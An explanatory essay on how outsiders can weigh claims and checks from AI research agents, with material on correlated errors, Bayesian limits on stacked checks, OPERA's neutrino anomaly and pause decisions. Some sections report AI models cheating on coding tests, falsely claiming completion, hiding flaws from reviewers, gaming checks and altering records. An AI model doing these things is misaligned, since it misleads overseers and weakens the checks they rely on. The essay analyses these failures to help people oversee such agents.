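AI checkers can also find faults that aren't there. In November 2026, Casey Handmer announced on X that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. According to his post, 150,000 papers had been indexed and 50,000 audited. The computer scientist Greg Durrett investigated the claim with Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia. Durrett (2026) explains in *In defense of astrophysics* that most of the 50,000 papers had only been searched for problems like plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot text, and that this search found very little. The 872 errors came from a closer look at 659 papers.

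A checker can easily report many errors that don't exist. Suppose it examines 50 statements in each of 659 papers, or about 33,000 statements. If it wrongly objects to 2.6% of correct statements, it will report about 860 errors even if the papers contain none.

Torrey reviewed a few of the alleged errors in papers he knew. The first on the list was in a paper on how the chemical make-up of galaxies changes over time, which said its simulations matched observations. Torrey thought this claim was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and not an error. Claude's proposed correction was barely readable and relied on one way of calibrating the measurements that astronomers generally avoid using by itself.

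Another supposed error involved the conservation of momentum in a paper by Philip Hopkins and colleagues, which describes how to simulate an exploding star pushing on the gas around it. In gas at rest, the pushes in opposite directions must cancel. The method strengthens each push to allow for effects too small for the simulation to show. Claude objected that it does so separately for each neighbouring patch of gas, which would break the exact conservation the paper claims. Torrey disputed this as well.

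An outsider could easily side with Claude here. If two opposite pushes of 10 units became 30 and 20, 10 units of momentum would appear from nowhere. The arithmetic is right, but it is relevant only if the method can produce unequal pushes like these, and knowing that requires understanding the method. A specialist can read the equations. Without a specialist, someone could run the code for a single explosion in still gas and add up the momentum afterwards, which would be better evidence than a second AI system's opinion of the first one's objection.

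We can't estimate from Torrey's examples how many of the 872 flagged errors are real, because he examined only a few and chose papers he was familiar with. Other checks of published work have been much more accurate. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for mistakes in AI papers. Human experts reviewed 316 of its objections and confirmed 263, or 83%. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published mathematics papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five of them, and the mistakes in all five were real.

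Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of mistake being checked. Bianchi and colleagues confined their checker to objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a miscalculated table. But whether a simulation "matches" observations is partly a matter of judgement, and a checker that objects to every generous phrase will always find more errors. An outsider who delegates the checking should therefore ask for testable evidence with each objection, such as a line in the logs that contradicts the paper or a case in which a theorem fails.

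Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, reports in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) that AI checks found at least one counterexample in 64% of 656 mathematics papers posted online before August 2026. Most of the counterexamples were minor or concerned cases that the paper's author clearly hadn't meant to include, but about 6% of the papers had a central claim that needed reworking. Among 137 papers posted in August and September, the share with any counterexample fell to 39%, and the share with a serious one fell to 1.5% (two papers).

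Many of Gehrunger's colleagues say they now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, which may explain the improvement. This practice also makes the same check less informative for readers. If an author has already removed everything a particular model flags, the paper will pass that model's check even if it still contains mistakes the model can't detect.

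## How much do several passed checks prove together?

Suppose the pipe report passes five checks. The agent's tables add up, and the manager's recalculation confirms that the formula would have caught 60% of last winter's bursts. The formula also works in the district whose records the company withheld. It finds nothing when someone shuffles the burst records, and it gives the same answers when someone renames the columns.

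If every true claim passes all five checks and 10% of false claims pass each one, a single pass has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.10, or 10. If the manager can multiply the five ratios, the combined ratio is 100,000, which raises a claim's chance of being true from 20% to above 99.99%.

Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, set out when this multiplication is valid. For two checks, both of these must hold:

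P(pass both, if true) = P(pass first, if true) × P(pass second, if true)

P(pass both, if false) = P(pass first, if false) × P(pass second, if false)

The first condition holds here because true claims pass everything. The second holds only if a false claim that has passed one check is no more likely than other false claims to pass the next. This is often not the case, because the same mistake can let a false claim pass several checks. For example, if crews measured soil acidity only when they dug up a burst pipe, the formula could pass all five of the manager's checks and still be useless next winter.

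Suppose that 5% of false claims have a flaw that passes all five checks. Each check still lets through 10% of false claims in total, because some of the others get past it by chance. For a claim that starts at 20%, the results are as follows:

| Checks passed | Ratio if independent | Confidence | Ratio with the shared flaw | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 71% | 10 | 71% |
| 2 | 100 | 96% | 19 | 83% |
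| 3 | 1,000 | 99.6% | 19.9 | 83% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 99.996% | 20 | 83% |

With the shared flaw, the last three checks add almost nothing. Testing the checks separately would not reveal the problem, because each has a 10% false-pass rate in both cases.

### The ceiling

Write s for the share of false claims with a flaw that passes every check. The chance that a false claim passes them all is at least s, and the chance that a true claim does so is at most 1. Therefore

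combined likelihood ratio ≤ 1/s

odds after all the checks ≤ odds before ÷ s

More checks of the same kind can't raise this ceiling. Raising a claim's probability from 20% to 99% means raising its odds from 1/4 to 99, a factor of 396. That is possible only if fewer than about 1 in 400 false claims have such a flaw.

An outsider will rarely know s, but can estimate it by having someone plant mistakes in sound reports and measuring the share that pass every check. If the checks catch all 59 faulty reports in such a test, s could still be as high as 5%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% requires a test with 299 faulty reports, all of them caught, and real mistakes may be harder to catch than planted ones.

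Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same kind of ceiling in a test for prime numbers. Each round of the Rabin–Miller test has at least a three-in-four chance of catching a number that isn't prime. After k rounds, such a number has at most a 1 in 4ᵏ chance of getting through, so 64 rounds should reduce the risk to 1 in 2¹²⁸. But a cosmic ray can flip one bit in the computer's memory and make the program accept every number. If p is the chance of such a fault, the false-pass rate is

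(1 − p) ÷ 4ᵏ + p

which never falls below p. Gunn and colleagues estimate p at 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ for a program that has been in memory for a month. After about 21 rounds, further rounds hardly help, and the risk remains more than 2⁸⁰ times the intended one. Memory that corrects flipped bits would lower it.

If true claims sometimes fail a check, a long run of passes can even reduce confidence. Gunn and colleagues consider police line-ups in which witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They suppose that 1% of line-ups are run so badly that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, the probability of guilt is 94% after three witnesses all pick the suspect, but only 59% after ten do. In a fair line-up, ten witnesses would be very unlikely to all pick even a guilty suspect, so a bad line-up becomes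 a likely explanation.

The trials in small villages could mislead the manager in the same way. Half of true claims and 5% of false ones pass such a trial. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the agent has seen the villages' records, in which case its formula passes every time. If the manager starts out 20% confident in the claim, two passes out of two raise that confidence to 84%, but ten out of ten raise it to only 22%.

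### Different methods with the same weak point

In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it with light and electron microscopes and after several kinds of chemical treatment. Biochemists also purified and tested it. Most scientists later concluded the structure was an artefact. Stegenga and Menon trace the error to a shared technique for preparing the samples.

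A claim can be true even if the checks supporting it share a weak point. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues gave six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that carried inherited traits from one type of bacteria to another. Critics replied that all six relied on the same purification method, which might have left up to 5% protein in the samples, and that this protein could be the real cause. The critics were right that the six results were not independent, but the substance was DNA. A shared assumption also does little harm if it is very well established, as the theory of lenses is, because s is then tiny.

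Even when two checks use unrelated methods, multiplying their evidence ratios can give the wrong answer. In an example that Stegenga and Menon admit is contrived, half the suspects in a murder come from the town of La Jolla. Of those, 60% have blond hair, compared with 40% of the other suspects, and the percentages for type A blood are the same. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Each clue alone favours La Jolla by a ratio of 1.5, so multiplying gives 2.25. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so the true combined ratio is 0.5, which is evidence against La Jolla.

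### Is varied evidence always better?

In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann found that varied evidence does not always support a claim more strongly than repeated evidence of one kind, other things being equal. Many philosophers had assumed that it does. In their model, an instrument is perfectly reliable with probability r. Otherwise, it answers at random, giving a positive result with probability a. Bovens and Hartmann compared two positive results from one instrument with one positive result from each of two instruments.

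Two positive results from one instrument support a claim more than one positive result from each of two instruments when (1 − r)(1 − a) is more than 1/2. If an instrument that gives random results rarely gives a positive one, two positives in a row suggest that its results are not random. The second result therefore makes the first more credible, and this can outweigh the advantage of using a separate instrument.

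Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that unreliable sources are more often biased than random. A broken scale, for example, may give the same reading every time, so a second reading adds nothing. With r = 0.3 and a = 0.2, the two models give these likelihood ratios:

| An unreliable instrument | Two results from one instrument | One result from each of two |
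|---|---|---|
| Answers at random, with a 20% chance of yes each time | 11.7 | 9.9 |
| Always gives the same answer, with a 20% chance that it is yes | 3.1 | 9.9 |

In Claveau's model, two fully independent instruments always provide stronger evidence than one. Claveau and Grenier later found, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, that testing a different consequence of a theory can provide weaker support than testing the same one again. In one of their examples, a first positive result raises confidence in the theory from 50% to 79%, but a second positive result, about another consequence, lowers it to 67%. This happens because each consequence would hold only a third of the time even if the theory were true, so two positive results from the same source begin to suggest that the source is biased.

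Critics have narrowed the exceptions but not eliminated them. Claveau had also found cases where making two sources slightly more independent weakens the evidence. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, argues that these cases come from a faulty measure of independence and disappear with a better one. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, consider biased studies whose results still depend partly on the truth, such as drug trials paid for by the manufacturer. In their model, repeating the same kind of study gives stronger evidence than varying it only if the biased version would be better than the unbiased one at telling true claims from false, which should be uncommon.

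Claveau and Grenier conclude that preferring variety is an "exception-prone rule of thumb". In their worst case, it is right for about three in four combinations of assumptions, though some combinations are more likely than others in practice. For an outsider using AI reviewers, the model with a fixed bias seems more realistic. The AI judges that graded the papers from *Into the Unknown* mostly gave the same answers when they graded them again, so asking the same judge twice adds little.

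### When AI agents assess AI safety

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute apply these concerns to a case where overconfidence could be catastrophic. They consider a plan in which AI agents do most of the research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended. People or agents would then combine the findings into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next AI system is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

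Their argument starts from research tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge. If developers train agents to win human approval on such tasks, the remaining errors will be mostly ones that reviewers miss. Agents that share weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and training data will also tend to make the same mistakes. Even when individual findings are sound, combining many interdependent ones can produce an overconfident assessment. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents may make mistakes unlike those people make, and may produce more research than anyone can review properly.

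### Training that changes what a pass means

We can test the step about human approval with some arithmetic. Suppose there are 200 reports, half of them true. Of the 100 false ones, 80 have a visible flaw, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 20 have a hidden flaw, which they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers pass all the true reports. Now suppose training removes 72 of the 80 visible flaws, either by making those reports correct or by teaching the agent to hide their flaws.

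| | Visible flaws | Hidden flaws | False-pass rate | All reports that pass | Passing reports that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 26% | 63% | 79% |
| After, if training corrects the reports | 8 | 20 | 67% | 95% | 90% |
| After, if training hides the flaws | 8 | 92 | 84% | 92% | 54% |

The review becomes a weaker check in both cases, with the likelihood ratio of a pass falling from 3.8 to 1.5 or 1.2. But a passing report becomes less trustworthy only in the second case. In the first, the agent's work has improved so much that a pass leaves the reader with more confidence than before, even though the check is weaker. The surviving errors will be harder to spot, as Bowkis and colleagues say, but there won't necessarily be more of them. Reviewers can't easily tell the two cases apart because they approve over 90% of reports in both. To find out which case they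 are in, they need a check that played no part in the training.

Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of attempts. These figures show that training had not removed such behaviour from those models. Because they include only errors that somebody caught, they don't measure how many escape notice.

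Selecting results has a similar effect to training, as when an agent reports only the best of 150 methods. How much the agent learns from each failure also matters. If the manager's five checks were independent, an agent submitting false claims at random would need about 100,000 attempts on average to pass all five at once. But if it sees each result separately and can fix one problem without affecting the others, it needs about ten attempts per check, or 50 in total. The manager can make this much harder by telling the agent only whether the whole set passed.

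### Nine judges with two votes

There is direct evidence that AI systems share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors (0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical). With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.2 votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6.

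When all nine AI models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Using models from different companies hardly helped, and the pair with the most strongly correlated errors was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kohli estimated that groups of people were equivalent to about twice as many independent votes as the AI panel, which supports the claim that AI errors are more correlated than human ones. Some of the AI "errors" may have been differences of opinion, because the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen. But the panel was also equivalent to only two independent votes on a test with fixed answers.

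Copies of one model are even less independent. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and that ten forecasters from different model families would have been equivalent to about 2.2. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

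Some correlations between errors make forecasters look less independent than they are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. It measures each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, even if they had nothing else in common.

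All these studies are about short judgements and forecasts, so we can't tell from them how often research agents make the same mistake in a long project. It can still be worth using a second company's model as a check, since the two judges of the *Into the Unknown* papers disagreed about some of them.

### Ten sound papers and one shared assumption

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next AI system is safe. All ten might rely on the same theory of why AI systems behave as they do. Suppose each study has a 90% chance of a reassuring result if the system is safe and a 30% chance if it isn't. If all ten results are reassuring, multiplying their likelihood ratios gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, and that each study would then have a 90% chance of a reassuring result whether or not the system is safe. The combined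 ratio falls to 10. Starting from even odds, the probability that the system is unsafe is then 9%, compared with less than 0.002% from multiplying the ratios.

Every paper could report its own results correctly, including its reliance on the theory, and the mistake would come from multiplying those results together. Bowkis and colleagues don't give a real example of a safety assessment failing this way, and they note that some methods for writing such assessments already map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. But these maps can include only the connections that somebody has noticed. Having more agents look may not help, since in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), groups of agents with the same evidence mostly accepted a rumour even after a vote or a review by a judge.

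### How far objective tests help

One reply is that much research doesn't depend on anyone's approval. A persuasive report can't change whether a proposed factor divides a large number or whether a forecast of next winter's bursts comes true. Joe Carlsmith argues in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* that a lot of alignment research consists of ordinary experiments, which people have a good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues agree that some tasks have clear standards, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment.

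Even when an objective test has a clear result, someone still has to judge whether it was the right test. Researchers cannot safely test a possibly dangerous AI system by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they have to test something else, such as whether the system answers honestly in a simulation. They then have to decide what the result implies about its behaviour elsewhere, and that decision depends on the kind of judgement that Bowkis and colleagues distrust.

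The water company is in a much better position because it can observe the outcome it cares about. If the list of pipes is poor, the company wastes money on digging, but it can correct the formula and try again. Bowkis and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest for claims where the real outcome can't be tested in advance and a mistake can't be undone.

### Checks the agent can't prepare for

The manager can prevent some of these problems by choosing the checks after the agent has submitted its final formula. The agent can't then adjust the formula to pass them. It may still guess which checks are likely, so it also helps to draw them at random from a longer list. Suppose the agent has prepared for 5 checks out of a possible 20. If the manager draws three, the chance that the agent has prepared for all of them is

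5/20 × 4/19 × 3/18 = 0.9%

If the manager always uses the same three checks, the agent can prepare for exactly those. Choosing three of the 20 at random protects less against an agent that has prepared for 15 of them, because it would be ready for all three 40% of the time.

Few checks on research come with a guarantee like the Rabin–Miller test's. Each round of the test uses a new random number, so the three-in-four chance of catching a non-prime holds even if an opponent picked the number being tested to be as hard to catch as possible.

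Choosing checks late or at random doesn't help against a flaw that all 20 checks would miss. To catch such a flaw, the manager needs a check with a different source of error. In the example with five passes, confidence stopped at 83% because 5% of false claims had a flaw that every check missed. A sixth check that caught four-fifths of those claims would cut that share to 1% and raise confidence to 96%.

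To find such a check, the manager can ask what single mistake would let the formula pass all five checks. All of them relied on the crews' old records, so an obvious candidate is an error in how the crews filled in the forms. The comparison with plastic pipes or a soil survey could expose that error.

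## When should a failed check stop the work?

Suppose the water company has started replacing the pipes on the agent's list when the manager compares iron pipes with plastic ones. The acidity figures predict bursts in plastic pipes just as well as in iron ones. Most likely, the formula reflects how crews filled in their forms. But acid soil might also damage plastic pipes indirectly, by corroding the metal fittings that join them, or somebody may have mixed up the codes for iron and plastic while preparing the comparison.

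A failed check can mean that the claim is false, that an assumption behind the check is false, or that somebody ran the check wrongly. The difficulty of choosing between these explanations is called the Duhem problem, after a French physicist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem*, he argued that experiments don't straightforwardly refute hypotheses. The encyclopedia's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that a hypothesis predicts something only in combination with other beliefs, so a failed prediction leaves open whether to give up the hypothesis or one of those beliefs.

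An agent could excuse any failed check by blaming the way it was run or an assumption behind it. Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, replies that an excuse can be logically possible without being reasonable. One way to judge an excuse is to estimate how often each kind of mistake happens. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 claims are true and that all 200 false ones fail a check. Another 80 true claims fail because somebody ran the check wrongly, and 40 fail because the check rests on a false assumption. A claim that fails has a 62.5% chance of being false (200 of 320). If other people repeat the check without making the same mistakes, those 80 claims pass, and the chance that a failed claim is false rises to 83% (200 of 240). Repeating the check is usually the easiest way to begin.

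### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011 physicists announced a measurement that contradicted one of the best-tested limits in physics, the speed of light. Their experiment, OPERA, under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, detected neutrinos sent through the rock from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, 730 km away. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reported that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, a lead of about 18 metres. They had apparently travelled faster than light by 2.48 parts in 100,000, and the effect was six times its estimated margin of error.

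An outsider could test this against an exploding star. Light and neutrinos from supernova 1987A had travelled about 170,000 years to reach the Earth. At the speed OPERA reported, the neutrinos should have been ahead by

170,000 years × 0.0000248 = 4.2 years

Detectors recorded the neutrinos at 7:35 on the morning the supernova appeared. *Challenges Confronting Superluminal Neutrino Models* (Evslin, 2011) notes that photographs taken between 1:20 and 2:25 don't show the supernova, while one from 10:40 does. The neutrinos therefore arrived about three hours before the first photograph of the supernova. Models of exploding stars predict a lead of a few hours even if neutrinos travel no faster than light.

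The check assumes that all neutrinos exceed the speed of light by the same proportion, but perhaps only high-energy ones exceed it at all. The supernova neutrinos had energies of 7.5 to 39 MeV, around a thousand times lower than OPERA's, so Giudice, Sibiryakov and Strumia (2011) say in *Interpreting OPERA results on superluminal neutrino* that the supernova limit doesn't apply directly.

This excuse can be tested too. The table shows what would have happened to the supernova's neutrinos if the excess speed grew with energy in different ways, assuming that OPERA's result holds at 28,000 MeV, the average energy in one of its samples.

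| Excess speed grows with | Lead over light at 15 MeV | Gap between neutrinos of 39 and 7.5 MeV |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it is constant) | 4.2 years | None |
| Energy | 20 hours | 42 hours |
| Energy squared | 38 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Energy cubed | 0.02 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

The supernova's neutrinos all arrived within about 13 seconds, so only the last row fits comfortably. But OPERA had also compared neutrinos averaging about 14,000 and 43,000 MeV. If the excess grew with the cube of energy, the higher-energy group's lead would be about 29 times the lower-energy group's. The measured leads were 67 and 53 nanoseconds, each with a margin of error of about 19. Alexandre, Ellis and Mavromatos (2011) reached a similar conclusion in *On the Possibility of Superluminal Neutrino Propagation*: only a rise steeper than the square of energy could satisfy the supernova data, and OPERA's own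 data made such a rise unlikely.

*Superluminal neutrinos in long baseline experiments and SN1987a* (2011) found that the result could still hold if the excess was close to zero at low energies, jumped at some higher energy, and then stayed nearly constant. Giudice and colleagues found a similar curve, but they calculated that faster-than-light neutrinos would generally make electrons exceed the speed of light too, by at least 10,000 times as much as experiments allowed. A defender of the result could have invented a theory to avoid this, but the explanation would then have needed several unusual features, and nobody had independent evidence for any of them.

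### How the team presented it, and what had gone wrong

Adam and colleagues cited the supernova limit in their introduction. They called the result an anomaly, said they would keep looking for unknown errors, and chose not to offer a theory to explain it. CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, a press release with later updates, said a change to Einstein's theory was an unlikely explanation and asked for independent measurements.

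In November the team repeated the experiment with pulses only three nanoseconds long, which let them match each of 20 neutrinos to the pulse that produced it. The neutrinos still seemed early. This ruled out a mistake in the statistical matching, but not a fault in the clock, because the repeat used the same one.

The clock ran behind because a badly connected cable delayed its satellite signal. The signal reached the clock through 8.3 km of optical fibre, and the team had measured the delay along this path to within a nanosecond in 2006 and 2007. When they measured it again in December 2011, it was 73 nanoseconds longer. The cable was letting too little light through, so the electronics responded late and the clock recorded every neutrino as arriving too early. An oscillator that ran slightly fast had partly hidden the error. With both faults corrected, the neutrinos' lead over light was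 6.5 nanoseconds, less than the margin of error.

Other instruments confirmed this. ICARUS, a neighbouring experiment with its own timing, measured seven neutrinos from the same November beam, all consistent with travel at the speed of light. *Time-Shift in the OPERA set-up* (2012) used 306 cosmic-ray muons that had crossed both OPERA and another detector, LVD. The muons took about 616 nanoseconds to travel between the two, so any change in the measured interval had to come from a clock. OPERA's times were shifted from August 2008 to December 2011. This check didn't depend on the distance to CERN or on any theory about neutrinos.

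Giudice and colleagues had suggested another way to separate a timing fault from a real effect: measure over a different distance. The T2K experiment in Japan sent neutrinos only 295 km. If they exceeded the speed of light by OPERA's figure, they would arrive about 25 nanoseconds early, a smaller lead than OPERA's because the distance is shorter. Many timing faults would produce the same error at any distance. An outsider can ask for a test of this kind whenever someone blames a failure on the equipment.

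Whether a failure counts against the claim or the check depends partly on which had better support beforehand. OPERA's measurement contradicted relativity, a true theory, because an instrument was faulty. Suppose, for illustration, that one careful experiment in 1,000 has a hidden fault this large, and that the chance of relativity failing in this way was one in a million. A fault was then about 1,000 times more likely than a failure of relativity. The margin of six standard deviations doesn't change this, because it accounted only for errors the team knew about. Kelvin's error in estimating the Earth's age came instead from a false assumption about heat, though his arithmetic was sound.

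### Forty false claims among 922 passes

The OPERA team could spend months on one anomaly, but a company that receives 1,000 claims from research agents can't do that for each one. Suppose 100 of the claims are false, and a quick check catches 60% of these while wrongly failing 2% of the true ones.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 882 | 18 | 900 |
| False claims | 40 | 60 | 100 |
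| All claims | 922 | 78 | 1,000 |

A claim that passes has about a 4% chance of being false, which may be tolerable for a single claim. But if a new project relies on ten of the claims that passed, the chance that at least one is false is 36%. If the agents produce 100,000 claims at the same rates, 4,000 false ones will pass.

A high number of failures also gives the company reason to trust the claims that passed less. In a batch of 100, it should expect about eight failures. If 20 fail, bad luck is a poor explanation, because that would happen only about once in 12,000 batches. The share of false claims may have risen to about 30%, perhaps after a software update. About 12 of the 80 claims that passed, or 15%, would then be false.

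The check itself may also have changed. The company can find out by running it on old claims that it knows to be true. If many of those fail too, the check needs repair. Counting causes as well as failures also helps, because 20 failed claims that share one faulty table are evidence of one mistake.

### What 300 clean audits establish

A quick check of every claim doesn't reveal how many errors it misses. For that, the company can choose some claims at random and have specialists examine them thoroughly. If 1% of all claims would fail such an audit, the chance of finding no failures among 300 would be

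0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%

If 300 random audits find no failures, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. When no audit fails, this limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of audits. If one of the 300 fails, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

The limit depends on the number of audits and barely on the number of claims, so 300 audits work as well for a million claims as for 10,000. This makes auditing one of the few checks that can keep up with research agents. But a 1% error rate in a million claims would still mean 10,000 errors, and the limit covers only errors that auditors can detect. If they catch 60% of false claims, the true error rate could be as high as 1.7%.

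The audits also have to be a random sample of the work the company wants to judge. Auditing the 300 most prominent results would reveal little about the rest, and clean audits of an old version of an agent don't show that a new version is reliable. Showing that errors are very rare takes far more audits. The company would need about 30,000 clean ones to show that fewer than one claim in 10,000 would fail.

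### When a pause is worth its cost

A failed check should stop the work when continuing would be expected to cost more than waiting:

pause if p × L > C

Here p is the probability of a serious error, L is the loss from continuing for some period if the error is real, and C is the loss from pausing for the same period.

Suppose the water company spends £200,000 a week on replacing the listed pipes, and £150,000 of that would be wasted if the formula is wrong. Pausing costs £40,000 a week in idle crews and bursts that the new pipes would have prevented. Pausing is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the formula is wrong exceeds 40/150, or 27%. Before the comparison with plastic pipes, the manager puts that chance at 20%. The expected waste is £30,000 a week, so the digging should continue. If the formula fails the comparison and the chance rises to 62.5%, as in the earlier count, the expected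 waste is about £94,000 a week and the manager should pause.

The pause is useful only if somebody uses it to find out which explanation is right. Here that would mean checking the codes for iron and plastic, then asking an engineer about the metal fittings. If nobody does this, the manager will have paid £40,000 and will face the same decision a week later with no new information.

The manager can also pause only part of the work. Some pipes are on the list mainly because they are old, and an ordinary list of old pipes would include them too. Crews can keep replacing those while the company postpones the ones that the formula chose because of their soil. This delays less work and keeps most of the benefit of pausing.

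### How far should the stop reach?

The right response depends on how far the cause of the failure extends.

| Cause | Response | Example at the water company |
|---|---|---|
| A slip in one result | Correct or withdraw it | One street has the wrong installation date |
| A fault in something that other results use | Suspend everything that depends on it | The soil table is unreliable, so all lists based on acidity have to wait |
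| A fault in the system that produces or checks results | Halt the programme and recheck its past work | The agent has been altering records to improve its scores |

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published the 722 mathematics manuscripts mentioned earlier. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse). According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI therefore withdrew the flawed manuscript and the two that depended on it, and left the other 719 online.

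The company also revised 14 manuscripts, as the Chinese news site 金融界 reported in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). Some revisions repaired proofs or corrected statements, and others made assumptions and dependencies clearer. A correction can be kept narrow only if the dependencies are clear enough to show which other results the error affects.

The narrow response seems right for the error that OpenAI found. A mathematician who relies on a false result may lose weeks of work, but a withdrawal with an explanation limits the damage, and removing all 722 manuscripts would have taken away many sound ones. The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the release, a poor estimate of its error rate because readers had had only a day and presumably began with the problems that interested them. A random audit would reveal more about the manuscripts that nobody had questioned. A group of professional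 mathematicians called for a much broader stop, urging colleagues to end all cooperation with OpenAI. The group objected to the release as a whole, which it described as a display of power, so its objection would have applied even if every sign had been right.

A wider response makes more sense when the process is at fault. Retraction Watch reports that the preprint server Research Square withdrew three manuscripts because the author who submitted them was involved in a paper mill, a business that produces research papers for sale. It also reports that a biology journal has pulled more than 100 articles from special issues because of manipulated peer review. Some of those articles may contain true findings, but once readers know the review was manipulated, they can conclude little about any of the articles from a pass.

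OPERA's fault affected only measurements that depended on the clock between August 2008 and December 2011, dates that came from the muon data. The experiment's main purpose was to find neutrinos that had changed from one type into another, which it recognised by the particles they produced, not by their speed. That work continued, and the team reported a second such neutrino at the same conference where CERN announced that neutrino speeds were normal.

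### False alarms and errors that can't be undone

When serious errors are rare, most alarms are false. Suppose one claim in 1,000 is seriously wrong, and the check again catches 60% of bad claims and wrongly fails 2% of good ones. It will raise about 33 false alarms for every real one, so a failed check means only a 3% chance of serious error. A pause is then worthwhile only if the loss it would prevent is more than about 34 times the loss from the delay. That is almost certainly true for a drug that might poison patients, but probably not for a misplaced pipe.

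A company could require two failures before stopping anything. If the two checks make independent mistakes and have the same error rates, a claim that fails both has a 47% chance of being seriously wrong, up from 3% after the first failure. But requiring two failures catches only 36% of serious errors, compared with 60% for a single check. It would be better to hold a claim briefly after one failure while someone runs another check, and to stop work more widely only if the claim fails both. If the possible harm is great enough, the hold should continue even if the claim passes the second check, until somebody has explained the first failure.

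When an error can't be undone, a pause is justified at a lower probability of error. If the error would do 1,000 times as much harm as waiting, a pause is justified once its probability exceeds 0.1%. Even 300 clean audits can't show that the risk is that low, because the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. The company would need about 3,000 clean audits, each able to detect the error in question. In some alignment research, the decisive mistake might not show up in any test that people can safely run, so a long record without failures would be weak grounds for continuing.

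Taken to an extreme, this reasoning could stop any project, because someone can always imagine a disaster large enough to outweigh its tiny probability. But a failed check supports this argument only to the extent that it raises the odds of a serious error. With the rates above, a failure multiplies those odds by 30 (60% divided by 2%), so a one-in-a-million risk rises to only about 30 in a million. Pausing can also do permanent harm. Patients may die while they wait for a sound treatment, and those deaths count toward C, just as harm to patients from a bad treatment counts toward L.

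It is often best to make the next step smaller. The water company could replace the pipes in one district and leave some of the listed pipes in the ground for comparison. If the formula is wrong, the company loses one district's budget and still has money to try something else.
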